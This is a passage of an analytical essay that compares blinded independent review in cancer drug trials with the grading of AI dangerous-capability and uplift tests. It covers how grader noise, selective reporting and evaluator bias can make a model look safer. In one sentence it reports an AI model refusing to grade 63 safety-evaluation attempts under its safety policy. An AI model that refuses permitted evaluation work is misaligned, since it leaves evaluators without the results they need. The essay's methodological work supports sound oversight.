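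Sponsors must also tell the FDA within 15 days about any reaction that is serious, unexpected and probably due to the drug, or within 7 days if it was fatal or life-threatening. Blinded classification is too slow for these deadlines and lacks the necessary information, so most large trials run it separately from safety reporting.

The separation could cause some harms to be missed. If a committee decides that a reported case of heart failure was really pneumonia, the case no longer counts as heart failure, and nobody may have recorded the pneumonia as a possible side effect. After the FDA raised this concern, the DCRI checked 2,982 rejected events from the two trials. It found 22 serious events that hospitals had not otherwise reported, including 2 that were both unexpected and possibly due to the drug. Fanaroff and colleagues concluded that the check found too few such events to recommend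 it for every trial.

At an AI developer, a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does a job closer to the monitoring board's, although its members work for the company. Blinding it would make little sense, because it has to know which model it is discussing and what else that model can do.

### What do regulators ask for?

The FDA doesn't need central review for overall survival, and under its imaging guidance, hospitals can use their normal procedures to record an unmistakable finding, such as a broken thigh bone or bleeding inside the skull. The FDA is much firmer about blinding to treatment, which it calls "almost always critical". It accepts readings by hospital staff even in some large trials, but only if the readers don't know which treatment the patient received or the trial's design controls bias in another way.

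For endpoints based on tumour measurements, the FDA says blinded central reviewers should generally verify the readings. It allows two main exceptions for progression-free survival. Central review may be unnecessary if the trial is double-blind and side effects don't reveal which treatment a patient is getting, or if a large randomised trial finds a strong effect and further analyses suggest that the local doctors weren't biased.

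The FDA also recommends independent review of tumour shrinkage, including in single-arm trials, where every patient receives the new drug. These trials have no comparison group, so they can hardly hide the treatment from the scan readers, but the readers can still be independent and apply the same rule to every scan. Dangerous capability evaluations, apart from uplift trials, mostly lack a comparison group too.

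A sponsor can ask reviewers to check a random sample of patients instead of all of them. This option dates from 24 July 2012, when the FDA (2012) asked its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider it. At the time, the agency expected central review of every patient's scans in trials whose main endpoint was progression-free survival, according to Citeline's trade press report *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events*.

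Lori Dodd, a statistician at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, summarised the outcome in a set of slides, *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*. Every member agreed that the FDA should consider sampling, but members advised against giving up central review altogether. They thought the prospect of an audit would itself discourage bias, but only if full review remained a credible threat. They didn't recommend a particular sampling method because they thought the methods weren't ready. Dodd personally considered full review "rarely necessary", but had helped to develop one of the two published alternatives.

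The FDA's 2018 guidance follows the committee's compromise. The sponsor has to write a detailed plan for the sample in advance, including how it will detect bias, and should consult the agency first. If the sample can't rule bias out, reviewers have to read all the scans.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first considers how large the likely error is and which drug it would favor. In its *Appendix 1 to the guideline on the evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2012), the agency accepts that readers will make mistakes, but is less concerned if the mistakes affect both groups equally and the drug's effect is large. The comparison between the drugs may still be valid if Ana's doctor is slow to spot progression in every patient, but that is less likely if the doctor is slow only with patients on the new drug.

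The EMA recommends full central review when local doctors' readings are likely to have important bias, or when the drug's effect will probably be moderate, so that a fairly small error could matter. If the sponsor can reasonably exclude bias, the local readings can supply the main result. The EMA also permits central review of only a sample of cases, but advises sponsors to discuss this with regulators case by case. Whichever approach they choose, sponsors have to fix the role of central review in the protocol.

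The agency adds that even full review can't recover scans that nobody took. If Ana's doctor had seen progression at week 12 and the central readers hadn't, she might have left the trial before the week 18 scan that would have settled the disagreement. The EMA suggests reading scans centrally as they arrive, or continuing to scan patients after the local doctor reports progression.

The EMA is revising its main cancer guideline, and its *Evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* page lists the sixth revision as the current version. The agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guideline* (2025) proposes a seventh revision that would also replace the 2012 appendix, with a timetable that points to a final text in late 2027. One priority is to make sponsors define more exactly which question a trial answers, including how they will account for patients who stop treatment early.

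### How common is it, and do reviewed trials succeed more often?

Sponsors use central review in about half of the trials where it would matter most. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Brown, Msaouel and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 phase III cancer trials with 127,518 patients. All the trials used progression-free survival or the closely related time to progression as the main endpoint, and industry helped fund 94% of them.

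Blinded independent central review supplied the main result in 111 trials (47%), and 105 (44%) were double-blind. Only 39 (16%) had both protections. Another 60, a quarter of the total, had neither for the main result, although some used central review as a secondary check. Central review became more common over time, while the use of double-blind designs didn't clearly change. In 50 trials, the published report didn't make clear who had judged progression or whether they knew the treatment.

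Trials with central review also met their main endpoint more often. Brown and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.18). Working back from this ratio and their totals gives about 81 successes among the 111 centrally reviewed trials (73%) and 75 among the other 126 (60%). The odds of success are then 81 ÷ 30 = 2.70 with central review and 75 ÷ 51 = 1.47 without it, and 2.70 ÷ 1.47 = 1.84.

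This comparison does not establish that review causes success, because it doesn't adjust for other differences between the trials. Brown and colleagues name the overall quality of a trial and its sponsor as possible explanations. A company with a promising drug and a large budget might be more willing to pay for central review, and its trial would be more likely to succeed anyway. When Brown and colleagues looked at central reading and blinding separately, neither had a clear link with success (odds ratios of 0.98 and 1.17, both with wide margins of error).

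Poor reporting may explain much of the gap. The 126 trials without central review include roughly 50 with unclear methods, and Brown and colleagues' figures imply that only about 22 of those 50 succeeded. Of the other 76 or so, about 53 succeeded, or roughly 70%. This is close to the 73% for centrally reviewed trials, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Central review could help an effective drug succeed, because more consistent readings make a real effect easier to detect. But if local doctors tend to favour new drugs, removing that bias should make trials succeed less often, especially for drugs that don't work. Researchers can't separate these effects using the success rate alone, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that trials are more accurate. To find out whether central review improves accuracy, they need to compare local and central readings of the same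 patients.

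## How often do reviewers disagree, and does it change the verdict?

Researchers can compare two readings of the same patients by counting how often the reviewers disagree, or by calculating the trial's result from each set of readings to see whether the conclusion changes. Cancer specialists commonly disagree about whether the disease has progressed in roughly one patient in five, but the trial's conclusion usually stays the same. The same amount of disagreement is more worrying in a capability test, because it tends to hide the effect the test is meant to detect.

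### Disagreement about single patients

In *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026) examined the central readings of 1,718 lung cancer patients from five trials. As in Ana's trial, each patient had two blinded readers and an adjudicator. The radiologists all had at least ten years' experience, but the two readers disagreed about whether or when the cancer had progressed in 675 patients (39%). They agreed that it had not progressed in 746 patients, and agreed on the date of progression in the other 297. So the two readers gave the same date for less than a third of the 972 patients in whom at least one of them saw progression.

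In about half of these disagreements, both radiologists saw progression but one reported it later, usually by only one round of scans. In roughly 20% of patients, they disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed at all.

New tumours caused the most disputes (41%), followed by changes in the total diameter of the measured tumours (33%). When a radiologist reported progression based on several signs, the final verdict was also progression 89% of the time, against 59% when the report rested on measured growth alone. Beaumont and colleagues treat the adjudicator's choice as the truth, but acknowledge that the real answer may be unknown.

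Local doctors and central reviewers disagree about as often as two central reviewers do. *Setting the standard* (Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 20,908 patients from 39 trials of treatments based on pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug. Most of the paper's authors work or used to work for Merck, which makes the drug. In 17.7% of patients, the local doctors and central reviewers disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed. The rate ranged from 11.8% in melanoma to 22.8% in liver cancer, and it was nearly the same in double-blind and open-label trials.

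In two-thirds of those disputes, the local doctor saw progression and the central reviewers didn't. Goldmacher and colleagues suggest that this is partly because local doctors know more about the patient. For example, a doctor who sees a doubtful spot on the liver may be confident that it is cancer if the patient's liver tests have just become abnormal, but the central reviewers don't see those test results.

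How often reviewers disagree also depends on how much they see. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a double-blind trial of regorafenib in advanced stomach and oesophageal cancer. Central reviewers disagreed with the hospitals about only 8 of 147 patients (5.4%). The hospitals accepted the correction in five cases and kept their own reading in three.

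For most patients, however, these reviewers worked from the hospitals' written scan reports and measurement sheets. Independent radiologists read the scans themselves for only 20 patients, and the first radiologist disagreed with the hospital in 8 of those. Six of these disagreements went away after further review, in which the radiologists learned which tumours the hospital had chosen to follow. The sample is very small, and the trial team added two of the patients after the main review, but 8 out of 20 is much closer to what Beaumont and colleagues found. An outsider who checks a developer's summary of a transcript would probably also find fewer problems than one who reads the transcript.

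### Is 19% agreement or disagreement?

*Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) gives a "concordance rate" of 19% between local and central readings in ICON6, a trial of the drug cediranib in ovarian cancer. The figure is easy to misread because concordance normally means agreement, which would imply that the two readings differed for about four patients in five.

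The 19% is almost certainly the rate of disagreement. Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues call it comparable with figures from similar trials, including 15% for AGO-OVAR16, 23% for GOG-0218 and 26% for OCEANS. Those figures match the disagreement implied by the agreement rates in the original reports. *Progression-free survival by local investigator versus independent central review* (Floquet, Vergote and colleagues, 2015) puts agreement in the two groups of AGO-OVAR16 at 84% and 86%. For agreement on whether the cancer had progressed, *Independent radiologic review of the Gynecologic Oncology Group Study 0218* (2013) reports 77% in GOG-0218, and *Independent radiologic review* (Aghajanian, Goff and colleagues, 2014) reports 74.2% in OCEANS.

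ICON6's own patient counts are consistent with this. Among the 271 patients in the two groups that the trial compared, central reviewers added a progression for 3 and removed a progression for 21. These changes affected the status of 9% of patients, so the rest of the 19% presumably comes from disagreements about dates.

### Why the hazard ratio barely moves

The hazard ratios in these trials changed much less than the disagreement rates might suggest.

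| Trial | Patients in dispute | Hazard ratio, local | Hazard ratio, central |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTEGRATE | 5% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| AGO-OVAR16 | about 15% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ICON6 | 19% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GOG-0218 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OCEANS | 26% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

All five drugs or combinations beat the comparison treatment on both readings. OCEANS had the most disputes, and its drug looked slightly better after central review. In ICON6, the benefit shrank noticeably but remained clear.

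An error that raises the event rates in both groups by the same proportion does not change the hazard ratio. The invented trial in the first section had 40 events against 60, and a hazard ratio of 0.5. If careless doctors reported 10% too many events in both groups, the counts would be 44 and 66, and the ratio would still be 0.5. The errors in OCEANS seem to have been spread evenly, since the two sides agreed on 75.2% of patients in one group and 73.1% in the other. But all five trials used a placebo, which gave doctors less opportunity to favour one group.

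Sjoquist and colleagues tested how much error a trial could tolerate. They simulated 10,000 trials of 150 patients for each scenario, with two patients on the drug for every one on placebo. In one scenario the drug's true hazard ratio was 0.60, and they moved the date of progression by four weeks in a random 20% of patients, earlier or later with equal probability. This reduced the chance of detecting the drug's effect from 84% to 76%.

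They then made the errors favour the drug by moving progression four weeks later for 20% of the treated patients and four weeks earlier for 20% of those on placebo. The average hazard ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.49. For a weaker drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.75, it fell to 0.60. Errors in one direction therefore distorted the estimate far more than the same number of random errors, which mostly made a real effect harder to detect.

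### How often does the conclusion change?

The Roche analysis by Lian and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on whether reviewer disagreement changes a trial's verdict. It covers all 49 randomised cancer trials that Roche supported between 2006 and 2020 and that had both local and central results, with more than 32,000 patients in total. Some trials compared more than two treatments, so there were 55 comparisons of progression-free survival. For 46 of them, the trial's protocol called for a formal test of statistical significance, so the local and central verdicts could be compared.

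| | Central: significant | Central: not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local: significant** | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| **Local: not significant** | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| **Total** | 18 | 28 | 46 |

The verdicts matched in 17 + 23 = 40 comparisons, or 87%. But two reviewers who decided by tossing coins would also agree half the time, so raw agreement makes reviewers look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

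κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the Roche trials, local review gave a significant result in 22 of 46 comparisons and central review in 18 of 46. If the two were independent, both would be significant in 22/46 × 18/46 = 18.7% of comparisons, and neither would be in 24/46 × 28/46 = 31.8%, so expected agreement is 50.5%. Observed agreement was 87.0%, which gives a kappa of (0.870 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.737. Lian and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement.

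Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI coding systems, gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items but would have agreed on 82 by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then only 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

Five of the six exceptions in the Roche trials were significant only by local assessment. Six cases are too few to prove that local assessment favours the new drugs, because if each exception were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would be significant only by local assessment about 11% of the time. The hazard ratios are better evidence, and they show a small but real difference. On average, the central hazard ratio was 1.044 times the local one (95% confidence interval 1.009 to 1.081), so a local hazard ratio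 of 0.70 would typically become 0.73 by central assessment.

Some individual comparisons differed by much more than the average. Central review made the benefit look more than 15% weaker in 17 of the 55 comparisons, and at least 15% stronger in 3. The 17 came mostly from smaller trials. Fifteen of them had a formal test, and 13 of those kept the same verdict. Whether a verdict changes depends on how close the result was to the threshold for passing, as well as on how far the estimate moved. A borderline drug can fail after a small change, even though a strong one could lose 15% of its apparent benefit and still pass.

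Lian and colleagues also looked at tumour shrinkage in 40 comparisons. Central readings favoured the new drugs slightly more than local readings did, by an average of 6.5% on the odds ratio, but the margin of error included no difference.

The six exceptions had little effect on what Roche did next. The company didn't seek approval for the treatment whose effect was significant only by central review. Of the five whose effects were significant only by local assessment, it submitted two to regulators, who approved both. It held back the other three because of borderline benefit, little support from survival data and extra side effects. Lian and colleagues conclude that central review didn't determine these decisions, and recommend using it only as a secondary check, in trials with a higher risk of bias.

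Lian and colleagues worked for the sponsor, which would save money if regulators accepted less central review. They included every eligible trial, which reduced the scope for a flattering selection. Presenting the result as 87% agreement is still open to question, because central review failed to confirm 5 of the 22 positive local results, or 23%. An earlier analysis they cite found the same verdict in only 78% of comparisons. Local doctors in most of the Roche trials also knew that central reviewers would check the scans, which may have made them more careful. The figures therefore don't show how local doctors would behave if nobody was going to check.

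### Random error makes a model look safer

Noise can hide a useful drug's effect, which is bad for patients and the sponsor, so the sponsor has a good reason to pay for careful readings. An AI developer running an uplift trial has the opposite incentive, because noise can hide evidence that its model is dangerous.

In a hypothetical uplift trial, 30% of people with the model actually succeed at a task, compared with 10% of people without it. A grader who doesn't know who had the model correctly marks 80% of the successes and 90% of the failures.

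Suppose the true success rate is 30% with the model and 10% without it, and the grader marks 80% of real successes and 10% of failures as successes. With the model, the grader reports a success rate of 31% (0.30 × 0.80 = 24% from real successes, plus 0.70 × 0.10 = 7% from failures). Without the model, it reports 17% (0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, plus 0.90 × 0.10 = 9%). The measured difference is therefore 14 percentage points, although the true difference is 20.

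The grader in the example has an 80% chance of marking a real success as a success and a 10% chance of marking a real failure as one. These chances are 70 percentage points apart, so any true difference between the groups shrinks to 70% of its size on average. Blinding can't prevent this, since the grader is already blinded and has no preference for either group.

Three graders can recover much of the loss by majority vote. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will recognise a real success 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2) and a real failure 97.2% of the time. The difference between the groups is then 20 × (0.896 + 0.972 − 1), or about 17 points. The third grader only has to mark the attempts on which the other two disagree, which would be about a fifth of the total.

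The effect on the trial's conclusion is larger than it looks from these numbers. With 60 people in each group, the chance of a statistically significant result is roughly as follows.

| | Success with the model | Success without it | Difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 81% |
| One grader | 31% | 17% | 14 points | 44% |
| Majority of three | 29% | 11% | about 17 points | 68% |

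A developer that used one such grader would miss this model's effect more than half the time, even if nobody biased the marks in the company's favour.

The majority vote helps less if the graders make the same mistakes. All three might miss one fatal error in the chemistry of a confident, well-written plan. If they always made the same errors, three graders would be no better than one, and their perfect agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was.

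Random error can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The grader in the example overstated both success rates, raising the rate without the model from 10% to 17%. When real successes are rare, there are so many failures that the few marked wrongly can outnumber the successes the grader misses. Most capability tests have no comparison group, so they could overstate a weak model's ability in the same way. This grader overstates true success rates below one third and understates those above it, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time would score 52%.

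When graders score plans on a scale and are as likely to score a plan ten points too high as ten points too low, the average for each group stays about right. The scores vary more, though, so the trial needs more participants or more graders to detect the same difference.

### How well do graders of AI answers agree?

Two graders like the one in the example would have a kappa of about 0.43 if a fifth of all attempts were real successes, and some published studies report almost exactly that. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) had two of its authors use a written rubric to mark AI models' answers to security questions. Their kappa was 0.41 on 237 answers from one set and 0.42 on 365 from another, and a senior author then settled the differences. Different kinds of error can produce the same kappa, so these results don't prove that the graders missed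 a fifth of the correct answers, but they do suggest that the grader in the example isn't unusually bad.

Agreement depends heavily on what the graders have to judge. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), three security experts scored material about web attack payloads, text that attackers send to a website to make it misbehave. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 on how severe an attack was, but only from 0.22 to 0.41 on explanations of what the attack was meant to do.

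Sun and colleagues then gave the experts concrete descriptions of what each score meant, and agreement on the explanations rose to between 0.53 and 0.65. After the experts discussed their differences, it reached 0.93 to 0.97. Because the experts were no longer judging independently, Sun and colleagues don't count this as evidence of reliability and rely instead on a fourth expert, who rechecked 200 entries and largely agreed with the final scores. A developer that published only the agreement after discussion would make its grading look far more consistent than it had been.

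Experts can disagree by more than the effect being measured. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI agents' analyses of lung cancer data. Giving some agents extra task-specific skills raised the average quality rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 on average. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for scores on a scale, was −0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small and the analyses were similar in quality, both of which can push this measure below zero, so the study treats its ratings as descriptive.

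Many developers use AI models as graders, which makes it easy to mark every answer several times. *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological image analysis, compared an AI judge with a cell biologist who hadn't seen its decisions. They agreed on 87% of 922 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.67. Their agreement was better than that of the two human graders in the software security study, although BIABench's items were narrower, such as whether a particular file supported a claim.

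The quality of the evidence seems to matter as much as who does the grading. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can design DNA constructs for laboratory work, had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade 387 attempts a second time without seeing the reported results. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 overall, but it was 0.98 on tasks with records from real experiments and 0.65 on the rest. Claude refused to grade another 63 attempts under its safety policy, a problem that could be much worse in a test about weapons.

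An AI judge can also agree closely with experts while being poor at ranking answers. In Sun and colleagues' study, 94.3% of an AI judge's scores were within one point of the experts' average on a five-point scale, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.49. Nearly all the answers scored close to the maximum, so a judge that gave every answer the same high mark would have done well on the first measure.

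Developers often check their AI graders against too few people to learn how much experts differ. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes using an AI model to mark long answers about biological threats, checking its agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert, and adjusting the rubric and grader in response to the expert's feedback. This may have improved the marking, but it can't show whether a second expert would have agreed with the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a model trained to match one expert may be copying an unstable convention. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer gets full credit for human grading only if it publishes a suitable statistic, such as kappa, or explains why none fits.

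The Amazon-led study by Gupta and colleagues used a more thorough process. Two technical experts graded each attack plan, along with two operational experts, who specialize in how terrorists and criminals work. An extra expert also graded the plan when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. The plan's score was the average of all four to six grades.

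The two panels still reached very different estimates. For biological plans made with the model's help, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. The study's rule used the lower figure, which was below the 4% threshold. The higher figure would have been well above it, but this was only one part of the study's test for uplift. Biology fell short on other parts too, so using the higher figure would not have changed the overall finding.

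Adding technical experts wouldn't close a gap like this, because the panels probably differ in what they know as well as in how carefully they read. Somebody has to decide in advance whose estimate counts, and a rule that takes the lower estimate makes a finding of danger less likely.

At the other extreme, a single expert graded every plan in a study for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, ten using the Beam model and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. One participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The report acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

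A second expert might have scored that one plan much lower, and most of the difference between the models would have disappeared. The second expert might also have found something useful in a plan that the first scored zero. With 17 zeros, two graders could agree on 19 of the 20 plans and still disagree about which model helped more.

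## How much bias does blinding remove?

Blinding guards against detection bias, the kind of one-sided error that did far more damage than random mistakes in Sjoquist and colleagues' simulated trials. Researchers disagree about how much of this bias real trials contain. Unblinded assessors are usually much more optimistic about a new treatment than blinded assessors judging the same patients, but researchers find almost no difference when they compare blinded trials with unblinded ones. Cancer trials show a small bias.

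### Judging the same patients twice

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Most trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes took a lot of judgement to assess.

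Each trial had two odds ratios for treatment failure, one based on the blinded assessor's verdicts and one on the unblinded assessor's. An odds ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically have found about 0.51.

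The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about all patients, especially those on the new treatment. They counted 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups (421 against 649) and 18% fewer in the comparison groups (563 against 686).

In the typical trial, changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In an invented trial with 86 patients in each group, blinded assessors find 20 failures among the treated patients and 30 in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is (20 ÷ 66) ÷ (30 ÷ 56) = 0.57. An unblinded assessor who counts five of the treated failures as successes gets (15 ÷ 71) ÷ (30 ÷ 56) = 0.39, about 30% lower. The blinded and unblinded assessors still agree on 167 of the 172 patients, or 97%.

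A high rate of agreement can't rule out detection bias. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a wrinkle filler whose rating scale had shown very good agreement in an earlier test, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87. But the treating doctors, who knew which filler each patient had received, put the benefit at 1.57 standard deviations, while blinded raters put it at 0.47.

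That gap was the largest among the 16 trials in the 2013 study, which covered 2,854 patients and outcomes scored on a scale. On average, unblinded assessors rated the treatment's benefit 0.23 standard deviations higher than blinded assessors did (margin of error 0.06 to 0.40). The blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 68% (margin of error 14% to 230%).

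Some of the gap may come from how the assessors worked rather than what they knew. In the wrinkle trial, the blinded raters looked at photographs while the treating doctors examined the patient's face. In the six trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the average difference was 0.09 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. In the other ten trials, it was 0.30. Trials with two sets of assessors are also rare, so they may not be typical.

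The bias doesn't always favour the new treatment. A third study in the series, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), found that unblinded assessors usually made hazard ratios look about 27% better for the new treatment, but in some atypical trials they favoured the comparison treatment by a similar amount. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of this research, those trials compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for a viral eye infection. The assessors may have expected the infusion to work better. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also suggest that a conscientious assessor may overcorrect for the bias they expect in themselves.

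### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no such effect. It used medical reviews that had pooled both blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. For outcomes that depend on an assessor's judgement, it included 397 trials in 46 sets. The average odds ratio in trials with unblinded assessors was 1.01 times the one in trials with blinded assessors (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18).

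If unblinded assessors were biased, the gap should be widest for the most subjective outcomes, such as ratings of depression. The ratio for those was 1.10, so the unblinded trials found slightly smaller benefits, though the interval was very wide (0.75 to 1.63). Moustgaard is a colleague and co-author of Hróbjartsson, and Moustgaard's team writes that the result surprised them.

The study's main weakness is that it compares different trials, which may differ in more than blinding. For example, trials with blinded assessors were also better at concealing which group the next patient would join, which should have made the unblinded trials look more biased than they were. But Moustgaard and colleagues point out that unblinded trials may also be more likely to accept a wide range of patients and to check less strictly whether they take the treatment. The treatment would then help less in those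 trials, which could cancel out the assessors' optimism. Adjusting for one factor at a time made little difference to the result, and there were too few trials to adjust for several together.

The two sets of results are also closer than they look, because the margins of error around 0.64 and 1.01 overlap. The 2012 study's margin extends up to 0.96 and MetaBLIND's extends down to 0.86, so an average exaggeration of about 10% would be compatible with both.

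The within-trial studies deserve more weight because their blinded and unblinded assessors see the same patients, so differences in patients or treatment can't explain why their ratings differ. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review of both kinds of research, rates the certainty of the within-trial evidence on yes-or-no outcomes as moderate and that of the between-trial evidence as low. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies*, another survey, concludes that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that trials keep using blinding until someone replicates their study.

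All of these figures concern the benefits of a treatment, whereas capability tests look for harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that unblinded assessors made no difference to how harmful a drug looked (ratio 1.00, 0.94 to 1.07), even for subjective outcomes. Unblinded patients did make a difference. After excluding trials that recorded no harms, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower in trials where patients knew their treatment. Like MetaBLIND, this was a comparison between trials, so it has the same weakness.

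In an uplift trial, the participants always know whether they have an AI model, and blinding the graders can't change that. Blinding the graders also can't correct for how hard somebody looked for a result. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that doctors may monitor patients more closely when they know which treatment the patients receive, and so find more problems. In the same way, testers who have heard that a model cheats may search its transcripts more thoroughly than another model's. A blinded panel that received only the flagged runs would judge each one fairly and still count more cheating for the first model.

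### Open-label cancer trials

The largest study of detection bias in cancer research, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023), estimated the bias at about 5%. It covered randomised open-label trials of drugs for solid tumours published between 2010 and mid-2021. Of 1,197 eligible reports, only 171 described using both local doctors and central reviewers, and 92 of these gave both results for progression-free survival. On average, the local hazard ratio was 0.95 times the central one (0.91 to 0.98), so a drug with a central hazard ratio of 0.70 would have a local one of about 0.67.

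Seventy-four reports gave both results for response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount. The average ratio was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09), so the local doctors didn't exaggerate the drugs' advantage overall.

The Roche analysis by Lian and colleagues gives a similar figure for open-label trials, where the central hazard ratio was 1.06 times the local one, compared with 1.01 times in double-blind trials. So most of the small bias in cancer trials may well come from doctors knowing which treatment a patient received.

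A bias of 5% is much smaller than the 27% that the 2014 study found for the same kind of outcome in other fields. The scoring rules may partly explain this. RECIST specifies what a doctor should measure and how much growth counts, while many of the outcomes that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied had no such rule. In their 2012 and 2013 studies, the bias almost disappeared for outcomes that needed only moderate judgement, although these subgroups contained just five and three trials. If the rules explain the difference, an AI developer could remove much of the bias before blinding anybody, by writing a detailed marking scheme.

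There are less reassuring explanations too. In 42 of the 114 reports that Funada and colleagues analysed, it was unclear whether the central reviewers were blinded. If some of them knew which treatment patients received, they may have shared the local doctors' optimism, and comparing their assessments with the doctors' would then understate the bias. Patients leaving the analysis early can also distort the central results.

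### What could the missing 38% hide?

Of the 149 reports that described both kinds of assessment for progression-free survival, only 92 (62%) gave results from both. For response rates, 54% gave both.

Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails to ask for the missing details. They received 15 replies, and only one contained enough data to use. The other 14 researchers said they had no access to the data.

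Many trial teams may have left out the second set of results to save space, because it matched the first. But Funada and colleagues think that sponsors are less likely to publish both sets when they disagree. If so, the 92 published comparisons would come mainly from trials where the local doctors and central reviewers largely agreed, and the real bias would be larger than 5%.

The following figures show the size of the difference. They count every trial equally and average the ratios on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for hazard ratios.

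| If the average ratio in the 57 missing trials were | the average across all 149 would be |
|---|---|
| 0.95, as in the published trials | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.73, as in other fields of medicine | 0.86 |
| 0.48 | 0.73 |

The missing trials could easily raise the exaggeration from 5% to 10% or 15%. The bias in cancer trials would match the 27% found elsewhere only if local doctors in the missing trials had halved the hazard ratio on average, which seems unlikely. But 10% or 15% would still matter for a drug close to the approval threshold, and nobody outside the sponsors can check which trials those are.

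The same gap could appear in AI testing. A developer that has both its own staff and an outside panel grade a test could publish only the result it preferred, and readers could not tell how far apart the two were. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit before grading began to publishing both results.

### Which kind of trial does a capability test resemble?

Local doctors overstate response rates in trials without a comparison group. In *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, Dello Russo and Navarra (2022) describe their earlier analysis of 20 phase 2 trials (mid-sized trials that look for early signs that a drug works), most of which had no comparison treatment. These trials reported 33 response rates, and the local figure was higher than the central one in 26 of them. On average, local doctors reported 17.5% more responses.

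This doesn't contradict the finding by Funada and colleagues, because a comparison group can cancel out optimism that applies to both groups. In 18 larger phase 3 trials that Dello Russo and Navarra also discuss, local doctors reported a higher response rate than central reviewers in 31 of 36 treatment groups, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were too optimistic about patients on both the new drug and the comparison drug. An analysis of 28 phase 3 trials found the same pattern, and the new drugs' advantage over the comparison was almost identical on local and central readings (ratio 1.02, 0.97 to 1.07).

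Suppose that central reviewers find a response rate of 40% with a new drug and 20% with the old one, and that local doctors report 17.5% more responses in both groups. The local doctors' rates are then 47% and 23.5%, so the new drug's response rate is still twice the old one's. But if the trial had no comparison group and the company required a response rate of at least 45% to continue with the drug, it would continue based on the local doctors' figure and stop based on the central reviewers'.

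Most capability tests are like the trial without a comparison group. One model takes the test, and the developer compares its score with a threshold or with experts' scores from another occasion. If the graders are generally strict or lenient, the whole error ends up in the score. Hiding the model's name would help only to the extent that graders marked this model differently because they knew which one it was or what depended on the result.

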